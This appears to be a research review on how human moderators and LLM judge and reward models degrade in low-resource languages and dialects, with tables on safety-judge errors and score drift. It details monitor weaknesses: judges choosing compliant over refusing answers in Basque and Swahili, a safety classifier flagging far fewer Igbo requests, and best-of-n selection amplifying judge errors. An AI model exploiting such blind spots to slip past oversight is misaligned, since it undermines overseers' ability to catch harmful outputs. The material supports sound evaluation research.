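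The software may have made the reviewers' errors worse. It learned from their past decisions, so if they had misread Palestinian posts, it would probably do the same. BSR thinks the software was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly for this reason.

Moderators are more definite about the role of dialect. In *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) study, Arabic-speaking moderators at TikTok and Meta said they received posts from any country in the region. One of them blamed most of the mistakes on not understanding the language. This is one person's impression, and the study has no measured error rates. Time pressure must also have contributed. A TikTok moderator had to review about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each, which leaves little time to work out an unfamiliar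 phrase from context.

TikTok had already divided the region into three parts, each with its own policies and list of slurs, and assigned moderators to one or more of them. It later merged two of the parts. Moderators told Elswah that the regional rules were confusing, and some experienced ones wrote their own guide for new colleagues. Sorting posts by region evidently doesn't help much if reviewers can't keep track of what each region's rules mean.

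*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), CDT's later comparison of Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, found errors in the opposite direction. Former Quechua moderators said harmful posts stayed up because the rules were in Spanish and some Quechua terms had no Spanish equivalent. The moderators understood posts containing these terms, but the rules gave them no clear violation to act on. In some cases a company had Quechua posts machine-translated into Spanish for review, so reviewers couldn't see anything lost in translation. Some users had noticed the weak enforcement and posted in Quechua to avoid moderation. Tamil speakers also reported that well-known slurs stayed up while platforms quickly removed similar words in other languages.

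Missing knowledge can therefore lead to too many removals or too few, depending partly on what happens to doubtful posts. The Quechua moderators needed a specific rule before they could remove anything, so doubtful posts stayed up. The annotators in Morocco leaned towards deleting them. A platform that measures only wrongful removals could mistake the Quechua system for a good one.

BSR recommended in 2022 that Meta send Arabic posts to reviewers by dialect or region. Meta (2025) reports that in November 2024 it launched a system that detects the dialect and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects fewer errors but has published no error rates from before or after the change. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content in their native language. Elswah and colleagues found its users largely satisfied but were unsure whether this approach would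 work on a much larger platform.

Keleg and colleagues suggest cutting the cost of review by reserving native speakers of a dialect for strongly dialectal posts and letting any Arabic speaker judge the rest. Strongly dialectal posts are also the easiest to route correctly. In DART, a dataset for naming dialects, agreement on the dialect rose by 38 points as sentences became more dialectal. Posts in the middle are harder to route because they are dialectal enough that some Arabic speakers may not understand them, but not distinctive enough for reviewers to identify the dialect. The savings would be smaller on social media than in many research datasets, since Bergman and Diab found that most posts from every country were in dialect. Even in the Saudi sample, which had the most standard Arabic, it made up only 31%.

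### Which faults get noticed

Reviewers with partial knowledge are probably best at catching blatant insults. One comment in Keleg and colleagues' data is almost entirely dialectal but contains the standard Arabic for "you insect". Those words were enough for all three annotators to mark it as hate speech. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, though, because a familiar insult could be part of a joke between friends or a quotation that the writer goes on to condemn.

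Confirming that a post is harmless seems to be harder than spotting a harmful one. When Keleg and colleagues split the datasets by label, the fall in agreement was most consistent for "not sarcastic", "neutral" and "not offensive". A reviewer can recognise an offensive post from a single word but has to understand the whole post to approve it. A half-fluent reviewer's approval is therefore likely to be less reliable than their objection to an obvious fault.

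Tone is a less reliable clue than an insult. Two annotators labelled a strongly dialectal tweet ending in a long "hahaha" as positive and one labelled it negative, perhaps because laughter can be friendly or mocking. Irony is hard even for native speakers, whose F1 scores on their own dialects ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. The Egyptians' poor result on Maghrebi text is the clearest sign that unfamiliarity with a dialect makes irony harder to recognize. Abu Farha and Magdy also cite Oprea and Magdy's earlier finding that whether people were native English speakers and which country they came from significantly affected how well they understood sarcasm in English.

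Reviewers who only partly know a language may miss local references, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Abu Farha and Magdy believe that annotators missed some sarcasm because it relied on regional culture, though they didn't test this separately. BSR describes a worker at one of Meta's contractors who found the name of the Al Aqsa Brigade on an American government list and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. People were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. BSR attributes the mistake to a lack of oversight at Meta, and a fluent Arabic speaker copying from the same list could also have made it.

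These studies did not test formatting errors or negation. Their annotators gave each post a single label, and a post's sentiment or offensiveness often shows in several places. In the painkiller message, the verdict depends entirely on the syllable *-si-*, so a reviewer's record on hate speech or sarcasm is weak evidence of whether they would notice that it was missing.

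## How well judge models tell good from bad in languages they know less well

Judge models usually get worse at telling good outputs from bad in languages with little training text, but how much worse depends on the task and the model. On safety questions, one judge chooses the right answer 89% of the time in English but the wrong one about two-thirds of the time in Basque and Swahili. On ordinary requests, some of the strongest judges agree with people about as well in Yoruba as in English.

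Much of this research starts from *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 4,981 pairs of responses in 18 languages. Son and colleagues tested twelve evaluators on it: four commercial judge models, three open ones and five reward models. In each pair, one response is either correct or the one people preferred, so guessing gives 50%. They report an average accuracy of 68.9%, although the twelve totals in their results average 66.7%.

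Judge models were 12.8% less accurate in low-resource languages than in English on linguistic questions and 18.4% less accurate on safety. The linguistic questions were about rhymes, alphabetical order and words that sound alike. Galician, a close relative of Portuguese, was the only low-resource language used for these questions, so the 12.8% gap is weak evidence about low-resource languages in general. GPT-4 scored 97% on the linguistic questions in English and 92% in Galician, but only 79% in German, which has far more text online than Galician.

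On maths, the evaluators did slightly better in low-resource languages. GPT-4 scored 76% in English and 84% in Swahili. The English pairs were harder, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 is better at Swahili. Son and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to generate 32 solutions to every question, then paired a right solution with a wrong one. They dropped questions for which they couldn't get both. This left 215 questions in Swahili but only 115 in English, presumably because Qwen solved most of the easier English ones every time. They also believe that Qwen's wrong solutions are more convincing in languages it handles well.

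### Judges that prefer the unsafe answer

Each safety pair contains two responses to a harmful request, one that refuses and one that complies, and the refusal counts as correct. The table shows how often six of the evaluators chose the refusal.

| Evaluator | English | Galician | Basque | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 91% | 87% | 65% | 66% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 89% | 73% | 32% | 35% |
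| URM 8B | 78% | 78% | 43% | 41% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 65% | 65% | 30% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 53% | 33% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 43% | 31% | 37% |

There are only about 90 pairs per language, so each figure has a margin of error of up to ten points. Even so, Prometheus 2 8x7B, an open model built for judging, is clearly better than chance in English and clearly worse than chance in Basque and Swahili. All six judge models do about as badly in Swahili as in Basque. Most do little or no worse in Galician than in English, probably because much of what they learned from Spanish and Portuguese carries over.

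Helpfulness is probably the misleading cue behind these below-chance results. A judge that can't tell that a request is harmful prefers a response that answers it to one that doesn't.

Causes other than language are also possible. GPT-3.5 chose the refusal in just 7% of the English pairs, though it presumably understood most of them, so it was applying the wrong standard for this task. Son and colleagues translated the harmful requests and answers with Google Translate, and a poor translation into Basque could have hidden the harm from any reader.

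### The shape of the decline across 122 language varieties

Eighteen languages are too few to show a trend, but MM-Eval also includes parallel texts in 122 language varieties, with 50 examples in each. The good texts are reading tests from Belebele. To make the bad ones, the researchers shuffled passages, questions and answers between tests, so a passage about courier companies might come with a question about colonisation. Judges scored each text separately. The task is deliberately easy, since a judge only has to understand enough to notice that the parts don't belong together.

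Son and colleagues measure how evenly an evaluator separates good from bad across languages with a consistency index:

index = (1/N) × Σ (ΔSᵢ / ΔSmax)

Here ΔSᵢ is the gap between the average scores of the good and bad texts in language i, ΔSmax is the largest gap in any language, and N is the number of languages. If the gaps in three languages are 4, 3 and 1 points, the index is (1 + 0.75 + 0.25)/3 = 0.67. Commercial judges scored about 0.8 or higher, while open judges and reward models mostly scored no higher than 0.6.

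An index of 0.5 could mean that the gap shrinks steadily from its maximum to zero across the languages, or that it stays at its maximum in half of them and is zero in the rest. The index also doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a judge that scored good texts a tenth of a point above bad ones in every language would get a perfect 1. But a high index does limit how many languages can have a gap of zero. If no gap is negative, a judge with an index of 0.8 can have a gap of zero in at most 24 of the 122 varieties. At 0.6, the limit is 48.

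For the three evaluators whose scores Son and colleagues plotted, the gap between scores for good and bad texts seems to narrow as languages get rarer, with good texts losing points and bad ones gaining them. Judgments of individual texts can still be completely wrong. Prometheus 2 8x7B gave a good test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it complained about a nonexistent question on battery life. It gave a shuffled test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where it praised a nonexistent passage about libraries.

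Failures like these fit the mixture formula for a judge that understands some texts and not others. Suppose a judge gives good texts 5 and bad ones 1 when it understands them, and gives both the same average score when it doesn't. If it understands a share q of the texts, the average gap between good and bad texts is 4q points. The gap therefore shrinks in proportion to q, even though each verdict is either sound or uninformative.

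### What low agreement between languages means

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when the same answer appears in another language. They used five judges and 25 languages, with answers to questions about a passage, maths solutions, translations, summaries and lines of dialogue. They treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They report an average of about 0.3, but the figures in their main table average 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

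Every answer the judges saw was correct, so their agreement may not be as poor as it sounds. Fu and Liu used the datasets' own reference answers because equivalent wrong answers in many languages are hard to obtain. The study measures only how often judges pass good answers, not whether they catch bad ones. A judge that passed everything without reading it would have an accuracy of 100%. GPT-3.5 passed 98% of the answers about passages and GPT-4o passed 92%, which may only mean that GPT-3.5 was more lenient.

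Kappa is also misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Suppose a judge passes 97.5% of correct answers in English and 97.5% in Swahili, and its mistakes in the two languages are unrelated. It passes an answer in both languages 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of the time and rejects it in both 0.06% of the time, so the verdicts agree on about 95% of answers. The agreement expected by chance is calculated the same way, so it is also about 95%, and kappa is zero.

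Fu and Liu's results include a similar real case. We can calculate the agreement between two randomly chosen languages from the share of answers passed and the kappa.

| Judge and task | Correct answers passed | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answers about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
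| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 64.3% | 0.10 | 59% |

The judge with the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, changed its verdict between languages about 21% of the time. GPT-3.5 changed its verdict only 4% of the time, but its kappa was 0.14.

Llama did fail on maths, though. It rejected more than a third of the correct solutions, and which ones it rejected depended heavily on the language. Its verdicts in English and Telugu had a kappa of 0.002. Verdicts in European languages generally agreed more with those in English, with kappas of 0.30 to 0.61 for Spanish and German on answers about a passage. Training for multilingual use didn't reliably help, since Aya Expanse, designed for it, was among the least consistent models on maths.

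Fu and Liu propose a majority vote among three open models, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse. They compare the vote with the worst of the three on each task, and it nearly always does better. It beats the best of the three on only two of the five tasks with yes/no verdicts and on none with grades. The vote's average kappa is 0.29 for yes/no verdicts and 0.20 for grades, while always using Qwen would have given 0.27 and 0.21. The vote is a useful safeguard for someone who doesn't know which judge is worst, but anyone who can test the judges first could choose Qwen instead.

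*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, October 2026) is a much larger study, with more than a million scores from four open models in 27 languages, using nine ways of prompting. Writing the instructions in the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Most of the texts were again correct references, so these shifts show a change in leniency but not whether either model became better at spotting errors. When prompts were ranked by the scores they produced, the rankings were moderately similar across judges for translation into and out of well-covered languages (a rank correlation of 0.46) but almost unrelated in low-resource languages (0.04). A prompt that works well for one judge in English may therefore work badly for another judge in Yoruba.

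Real differences in quality can easily be mistaken for a judge's bias. In one of the researchers' results, language explained 32.5% of the variation in translation scores, but only 3% after they removed the only dataset of machine translations, which are better in some languages than in others.

### Scores for good and bad answers in Basque

Measuring how well a judge tells good answers from bad requires answers of varying quality. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) used two such sets in English, Spanish and Basque. For RECON, GPT-4o wrote answers meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5, and professional translators corrected the Spanish and Basque versions. For FLASK, people scored the original English answers, and the researchers machine-translated the answers without correcting the translations. The table gives the correlation between the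 judges' scores and the intended scores in RECON or the human scores in FLASK, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Like pairwise accuracy, the correlation doesn't change if a judge adds a point to every score.

| Judge | RECON: English | Spanish | Basque | FLASK: English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.28 | – | 0.08 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
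| M-Prometheus | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

On RECON, the five judges are almost equally good in English, but their scores in Basque range from 0.27 to 0.73. Testing them in English would not have shown that Prometheus 1 would fail. Similarly, Son and colleagues had five reward models pick the best of 32 solutions to competition maths problems in several languages. A model's rank on MM-Eval predicted how well it chose, but its rank on an English benchmark did not, though five models is a very small sample.

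GPT-5.2, the newest judge in the table, also declines, from 0.84 to 0.70 on RECON and from 0.68 to 0.61 on FLASK. Some of the decline on FLASK may come from the translations. If a machine translation into Basque introduces a mistake, the answer deserves a lower score than people gave the English original, and a judge that marks it down for the mistake will seem wrong.

Zubiaga and colleagues also compared two ways of building a Basque judge with 8 billion parameters. They trained Latxa, a version of Llama that was already good at Basque, on English examples of judging, and ordinary Llama on the same examples in Basque. Latxa reached a correlation of 0.76 in Basque, and Llama reached 0.72. This modest difference suggests that being good at a language helps a judge model more than being trained to judge in it.

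Training a model on judging examples can also make it a worse judge on tasks unlike those examples. Training the 70-billion-parameter Latxa on judging examples raised its correlation on the Basque version of RECON, which resembles the training data, from 0.75 to 0.83. On FLASK, which doesn't, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.34.

### Stronger judges in Yoruba

Research on low-resource languages is still limited. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) counted 33 papers on multilingual judges, and only 8 of them took at least half their test languages from low-resource ones. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) is a recent benchmark that includes Yoruba, a neglected language. Native or near-native speakers of seven languages compared pairs of model responses, choosing the better one or declaring a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety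 and overall quality. Twelve judge models then did the same, with instructions in the language of the responses.

The scores below are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the three possible verdicts so that a judge can't do well just by always choosing the most common one. An unusable verdict counts as an error.

| Judge | English score | Yoruba score | Usable verdicts, English | Usable verdicts, Yoruba |
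|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5 | 49.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 39.9 | 46.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.4 | 40.1 | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 41.5 | 34.3 | 99% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33.3 | 26.4 | 85% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 11.0 | 69% | 13% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.5 | 0.5 | 52% | 2% |
| Always the most common verdict | 25.7 | 27.1 | – | – |

Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude judge at least as well in Yoruba as in English. Qwen3 scores higher than GPT-5 and Claude in English but well below them in Yoruba, and the smallest models do far worse in Yoruba than in English.

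Some of the apparent advantage in Yoruba comes from the study's design. All the judges declare ties less often than people do. People declared ties in 59% of the English comparisons but only 35% of the Yoruba ones, so the judges had fewer chances to miss a tie in Yoruba. The English responses also came from older models. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing the differences between languages to language alone. One annotator labelled each pair and someone else then reviewed the label, so the study can't show how often people would have agreed with each other. Still, Gemini and GPT-5 score far above the 27.1 that a judge could get in Yoruba by always giving the most common verdict, so they evidently understand much of what they compare.

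The small models' scores collapse partly because the models often fail to write a usable verdict. Llama 3.1 8B gave one on only 13% of the Yoruba questions. About 46% of those verdicts matched the human label, compared with 31% of its usable verdicts in English. The questions it answered may have been the easy ones, but its score of 11.0 clearly reflects both poor judgment and an inability to follow instructions in Yoruba. As with other tasks, models can lose the ability to write a rare language before they lose the ability to read it. A tester could separate poor judgment from failure to follow instructions by giving the instructions in English.

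Voting didn't help here either. A majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9 on average across the languages, while Gemini alone scored 49.4. The judges tended to make the same mistakes. When one of the five got a comparison wrong, another also got it wrong 69% of the time, although each judge was wrong on only 38% of comparisons overall.

Asking judges for reasons is not a dependable safeguard. Giving reasons raised the average score by 1.4 points when the judges assessed all five qualities at once, but lowered it by 1.5 when they assessed each quality separately. In a check in English, Norwegian and Urdu, people read judges' explanations for wrong verdicts. They could identify the judge's verdict from 87% of these explanations and the correct verdict from only 2%. When a judge is wrong, a supervisor who reads only its explanation would therefore usually find a coherent case for the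 wrong choice.

### Which tasks suffer most

Judge models can reach some verdicts with very little reading. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write articles based on 440 false claims in eight languages, and native speakers labelled each response as complying or refusing. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, acting as judges, matched these labels about 90% of the time. Agreement was above 85% in most languages but notably lower in Igbo. An article looks quite different from a refusal, so a judge may need to recognise only a few words to tell them apart.

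These accuracies are hard to compare between languages because the share of compliant responses also varies. Llama 3.3 complied with more than 97% of the requests in Nepali, so a judge that labeled every one of those responses compliant would be more accurate than either real judge was on average.

Deciding whether the request itself is harmful takes more understanding. Khan and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens requests before a model answers them. It flagged 43% of the requests as unsafe in English, 42% in Nepali and between 32% and 50% in five other languages, but only 9% in Igbo. Across these eight languages, detection seems to stay roughly level until it drops sharply in Igbo. All the requests were for misinformation, so the figures don't show whether the classifier failed to recognise harm in Igbo or was just less likely to flag any request in that language,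 harmful or not.

Errors in wording and meaning may be the hardest for judge models to catch. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people label the mistakes in 12,500 model-written code comments in English, Dutch, Chinese, Greek and Polish. Judge models' judgments matched people's more closely than those of any other automatic method. But they were inconsistent across languages and too critical overall, and they didn't reliably detect mistakes in language and meaning. Language mistakes were up to 15 times as common outside English, so this weakness matters more for non-English comments.

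Some strong judges do almost as well in languages they know less well when they compare ordinary responses or only have to recognise a refusal, at least in languages as well covered as Yoruba. The decline seems gradual when judges grade overall quality or check that a text is coherent, although most of the evidence for this is averaged over many languages. Weaker judges do fall to roughly chance. On Basque answers, Prometheus 1's scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with human scores. Results on the safety pairs are worse still, because a judge can follow a Basque conversation well enough to see which response is helpful and still miss that helping is the mistake.

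## Why scores rise when a judge understands less

A judge model can rank answers well in a language and still be unsafe to use there. If its scores rise in that language, more bad answers pass a fixed threshold, and pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the rise.

*Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023) was an early report of such drift. It compared GPT-4's scores with more than 20,000 human judgments and found that GPT-4 leaned towards high scores, even on texts where the human annotators disagreed. All the languages were well covered. An application running on GPT-4 had produced the texts, so the high scores may partly reflect a preference for its own writing.

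### The same answers in 23 languages

In July 2026, researchers reported a more direct test. They gave four prompted judge models and four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages, taken from M-RewardBench, a translated collection of answer pairs covering ordinary chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. To study the scores, they used only the worse answer from each pair, so a high score was usually a mistake.

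The judge models gave these answers an average of 3.71 out of 5 in Hindi, 3.51 in Greek, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models tended to give higher average scores in languages with less text (rank correlation −0.81). They scored Greek and Hebrew highest and English lowest.

The pattern has exceptions. Indonesian has far less text than English but received some of the lowest reward scores. M-Prometheus, one of the judge models, was stricter on safety in Arabic (1.67) than in English (2.43). None of the 23 languages has as little text as Yoruba or Fijian, so the trend might not continue in languages like those.

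The researchers then set a single pass line for each reward model at the median score and applied it to all languages. The gap between the languages with the highest and lowest pass rates averaged 43 percentage points on harder chat, 37 on safety, 34 on ordinary chat and 20 on reasoning.

Pairwise accuracy often stayed above 90%, but one reward model, URM, fell from 97% on English chat to 56% on Hebrew chat, close to guessing. The judge models' figures are also inflated because a tie counted as correct, so a judge that gave every answer a 4 would have scored 100%.

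Similarly, a study summarised in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* found that people and judge models agreed fairly well when choosing between two answers, but less well when scoring answers one at a time, especially in Bengali and Odia.

### Two pairs of curves and one pass line

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, another reward model, passes 23% of the worse safety answers in English and 67% of the same answers in Ukrainian. Its pairwise accuracy is 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. In Ukrainian, then, it is slightly worse at telling good answers from bad and much more lenient.

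To separate the two changes, imagine each language's scores as two bell curves of equal width, one for good answers and one for bad. Put the pass line at zero and measure distances in standard deviations. The share of bad answers that pass gives the position of the bad curve. Pairwise accuracy gives the distance between the curves, d′, since under these assumptions

pairwise accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

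| | English | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the bad curve | −0.74 | +0.44 |
| Centre of the good curve | +1.35 | +2.03 |
| Distance between them (d′) | 2.09 | 1.59 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.30 | −1.24 |
| Bad answers passed | 23% | 67% |
| Good answers passed (estimate) | 91% | 98% |

In English, the pass line runs between the two curves. In Ukrainian, both curves shift toward higher scores, and even the average bad answer passes.

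The model would pass about 31% of the bad answers in Ukrainian if only its discrimination had changed, and about 58% if only its leniency had changed. Weaker discrimination therefore accounts for only eight or nine points of the 44-point increase, and leniency for the rest.

The real curves probably overlap more than these do, because comparing two answers to the same question is easier than separating good answers from bad across different questions. More overlap would lower the estimated share of good answers that pass, but it wouldn't affect the 23% and 67%, which the researchers measured.

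The median is a loose pass line for safety. A stricter line would narrow the gap in percentage points but widen it in relative terms. If the line passed only 1% of the bad English answers, the same curves imply that about 13% of the bad Ukrainian ones would still pass.

### Whether uncertainty raises the scores

The researchers suggest that models give higher scores when they are less certain. A model may have a strict standard for good text in a language it knows well but a vaguer one in a language it knows less well, so it finds fewer faults there.

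They measured uncertainty mainly by how much an answer surprised the language model underlying each reward model:

total surprise = −Σ log P(token | question and preceding tokens)

The content is the same in every language, so a higher total should mean that the language is harder for the model. The correlation between average surprise and average reward score was 0.81 across the 23 languages, and the correlation for individual answers was 0.50.

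This measure is hard to distinguish from the number of tokens in a text. For URM, total surprise is 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, but surprise per token is almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. Nearly all of the difference comes from the tokenizer splitting Hebrew into more pieces. The researchers use the total because, they argue, an average per token would hide the uncertainty. But the same data would also fit a model that gives higher scores to texts with more tokens.

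The figures per token are also suspiciously high, so something may have gone wrong with this measurement. URM is based on Llama 3.1, which chooses from about 128,000 tokens. Guessing evenly among them would give a surprise of about 12 nats per token, or 17 bits, so a value of 34 is worse than guessing in either unit.

Other measures that don't use token probabilities provide better support. URM rates each answer on five attributes, and scores were higher in languages where these ratings disagreed more (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers also sampled five judgments of each answer from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 and measured how much the judgments differed in meaning. This difference correlated with scores at 0.68 for Qwen and 0.65 for Llama across languages, but only at 0.19 and 0.24 across individual answers.

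Uncertainty doesn't account for the whole effect of language. The researchers predicted each reward score from total surprise, and adding language significantly improved the prediction in 15 of 16 combinations of model and category. On average, language explained a further 5% of the variation in scores. For Skywork's Llama model on harder chat, surprise alone explained 1.4% of the variation, and adding language raised this to 20.5%.

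If uncertainty itself raised scores, more surprising answers should also score higher than other answers in the same language, such as Greek. All four reward models showed this pattern on average for reasoning and safety questions, but on both kinds of chat, three of the four gave the more surprising answers lower scores.

Uncertainty is therefore a useful warning sign, but the evidence that it causes the drift is weak. The correlation is based on only 23 languages, and it could come from other factors that often accompany scarce text, such as an unfamiliar script or a lack of human ratings in the training data.

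### A high score by default

Judges are often generous in English too, which suggests a simpler explanation. A judge may start from a high score and take off points for the faults it notices. If it understands less, it notices fewer faults and takes off fewer points.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models without reference answers and found that their ratings bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong in isolation. Judges also tend to approve too much when checking code. In a test described in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 models checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, and most approved nearly all of it, whether or not it was correct.

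Giving the judge the right answer can remove much of this generosity. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that the judges tended to give incorrect answers too much credit. Adding a reference answer changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and a check against human labels generally supported the changes. The 85% is an extreme case, but it shows that a judge can pass an answer without knowing whether it is right.

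Missing knowledge can raise a judge's scores and also make it worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had judges grade 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. Without the answer key, the two smaller judges couldn't reliably distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so raising the pass mark alone would not have fixed their grading.

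Even with the answer key, the smallest judge, Qwen3-8B, passed 17% of the wrong answers and rejected 7% of the correct ones. It passed 32.5% of all answers, though its error rates imply that only about 21% were correct. Because most answers were wrong, passing even a fairly small share of them inflated the score by about half.

Doubt can also make an overseer stricter. The annotators in Morocco were more inclined to delete posts in less familiar dialects. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) predicts a similar effect in AI overseers that read a long record of how another system did its work. Each step they can't verify may give them another reason to reject the result, even if they are no worse at telling good work from bad. Whether an overseer becomes stricter or more lenient may depend on whether it distrusts or accepts what it can't check.

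### When good answers lose points

In MM-Eval's 122-language test, judges scored bad texts higher in rarer languages but good texts lower. Son and colleagues presented this as qualifying Hada and colleagues' claim that scores simply rise.

Scores can rise when a judge understands less if it gives a default score to answers it doesn't understand. Suppose a judge gives good answers 4.5 and bad ones 2 when it understands them, and gives 4 to anything it doesn't understand. If it understands only half the answers of each kind, the average for bad answers rises from 2 to 3, while the average for good ones falls from 4.5 to 4.25. The July 2026 experiment scored only the worse answers, so it would have shown only the increase.

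That can't fully explain the Ukrainian result, though. If the bad answers' scores had risen by 1.18 standard deviations while the good answers' scores stayed the same, pairwise accuracy would have dropped to about 74%. It was 87%, so the good answers' scores must have risen too.

Whether the scores of good answers rise or fall may depend on how high they start. The good texts in Son and colleagues' test were coherent reading exercises that probably scored near the top of the scale in English, so their scores had little room to rise. Answers to safety questions may have more room. Both experiments used the same Skywork model, so a single judge can apparently show both patterns.

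### A separate pass line for each language

The most direct remedy is to recentre the scores. The researchers calculated how far each language's average score was from the overall average, then subtracted that difference from every score in the language:

adjusted score = score − (language average − overall average)

This is the same as giving each language its own pass line. On average, it cut the gap in pass rates from 33 points to 12. The adjustments were estimated from the same answers they were tested on, so the remaining gap would probably be larger on new answers.

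Some of the remaining gap comes from reward scores varying more in some languages than in others. They varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, which would happen if good and bad answers received closer scores in those languages. About 19% of the variation left after recentring came from particular answers scoring differently in particular languages, which a single adjustment per language can't correct.

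A separate pass line for Ukrainian corrects the judge's leniency, but doesn't make it better at telling good answers from bad ones. In the Skywork example, raising the Ukrainian line until only 23% of bad answers pass would reduce the share of good answers that pass to about 80%, compared with 91% in English. The service would still have to hold back twice as many good answers in Ukrainian to get the same protection against bad ones.

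Recentring also assumes that answers are equally good in every language. This is roughly true when they are translations of one another, but often false in real use. If a model writes worse answers in Swahili than in English, matching the average scores in live traffic would hide the difference and pass too many bad Swahili answers. The adjustment should therefore be calculated from matched content or from answers that someone competent has checked.

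Separate pass lines work only if the system identifies the language correctly, and identification is less reliable for languages with little text. If the system gets the language wrong, it can apply a much looser line than intended. With Skywork's model, the median safety score was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi, so a Hindi answer judged by the English line needs far fewer points to pass. When the language is uncertain, using the strictest line would be safer.

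### Correcting scores without human labels

Collecting checked answers in every language is expensive. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, propose a correction that needs only the scores that several judges give to the same items in several languages. For each judge and language, they calculate

adjustment = judge's average in this language − judge's overall average − all judges' average in this language + average of all scores

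and subtract the result from the judge's scores in that language. This removes any tendency of one judge to be more generous in a language than the other judges' scores would suggest.

For example, suppose judge A averages 3.0 in English and 4.0 in Ukrainian, while judge B averages 3.4 and 3.6. The correction gives both judges 3.2 in English and 3.8 in Ukrainian. The judges now agree, but their average rise of 0.6 points from English to Ukrainian remains. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters a great deal here because different evaluators in the July 2026 experiment tended to be generous in the same languages.

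The correction does make the judges more consistent across languages. Mahmood and colleagues ranked six judges by the average scores they gave, using 55 software tasks and eight languages. On tasks not used to calculate the correction, it raised the average correlation between the rankings in different languages from 0.65 to 0.90. This means that the most generous judge in one language is more often the most generous in another, but it doesn't show that the scores are more accurate.

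The paper's strongest evidence comes from a comparison with human preferences in seven languages, where agreement rose from 68.7% to 76.6%. The source of this gain is unclear. The test took the difference between two answers' scores and averaged it across five judges. The adjustments add up to zero across the judges, and each applies equally to both answers, so the formula alone shouldn't change which answer the group prefers. The gain may come from another step in the procedure. Ties could also matter, since they counted as disagreements and breaking them, even at random, would raise agreement.

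The method helps find a judge that behaves unusually in one language, but it can't set a safe pass line if all the judges are too generous in that language. Some human labels are still necessary, though perhaps not many. In AICET's tests on code feedback, a correction based on even the smallest set of human-labelled examples was more accurate than every method of combining judges.

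## What happens when the judged system is stronger or is selected on the judge's scores

In a fixed test, an overseer judges outputs that someone collected in advance. In use, its scores often affect what it sees or approves next. For example, a service might send the highest-scoring of several replies, or a developer might train a model to score higher. The judged model may also be more capable than the ones that wrote the test answers. Either change can make the overseer's mistakes much more common than they were in the test.

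### Choosing the best-scored reply

Suppose that 1% of a model's replies are bad but an overseer mistakes them for excellent and scores them above all others. A service that sends the first reply sends one of these 1% of the time. If the model instead writes n independent replies and the service sends the one with the highest score, it avoids a misread reply only if there are none among the n. The probability of that is 0.99^n, so the failure rate is

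1 − 0.99^n

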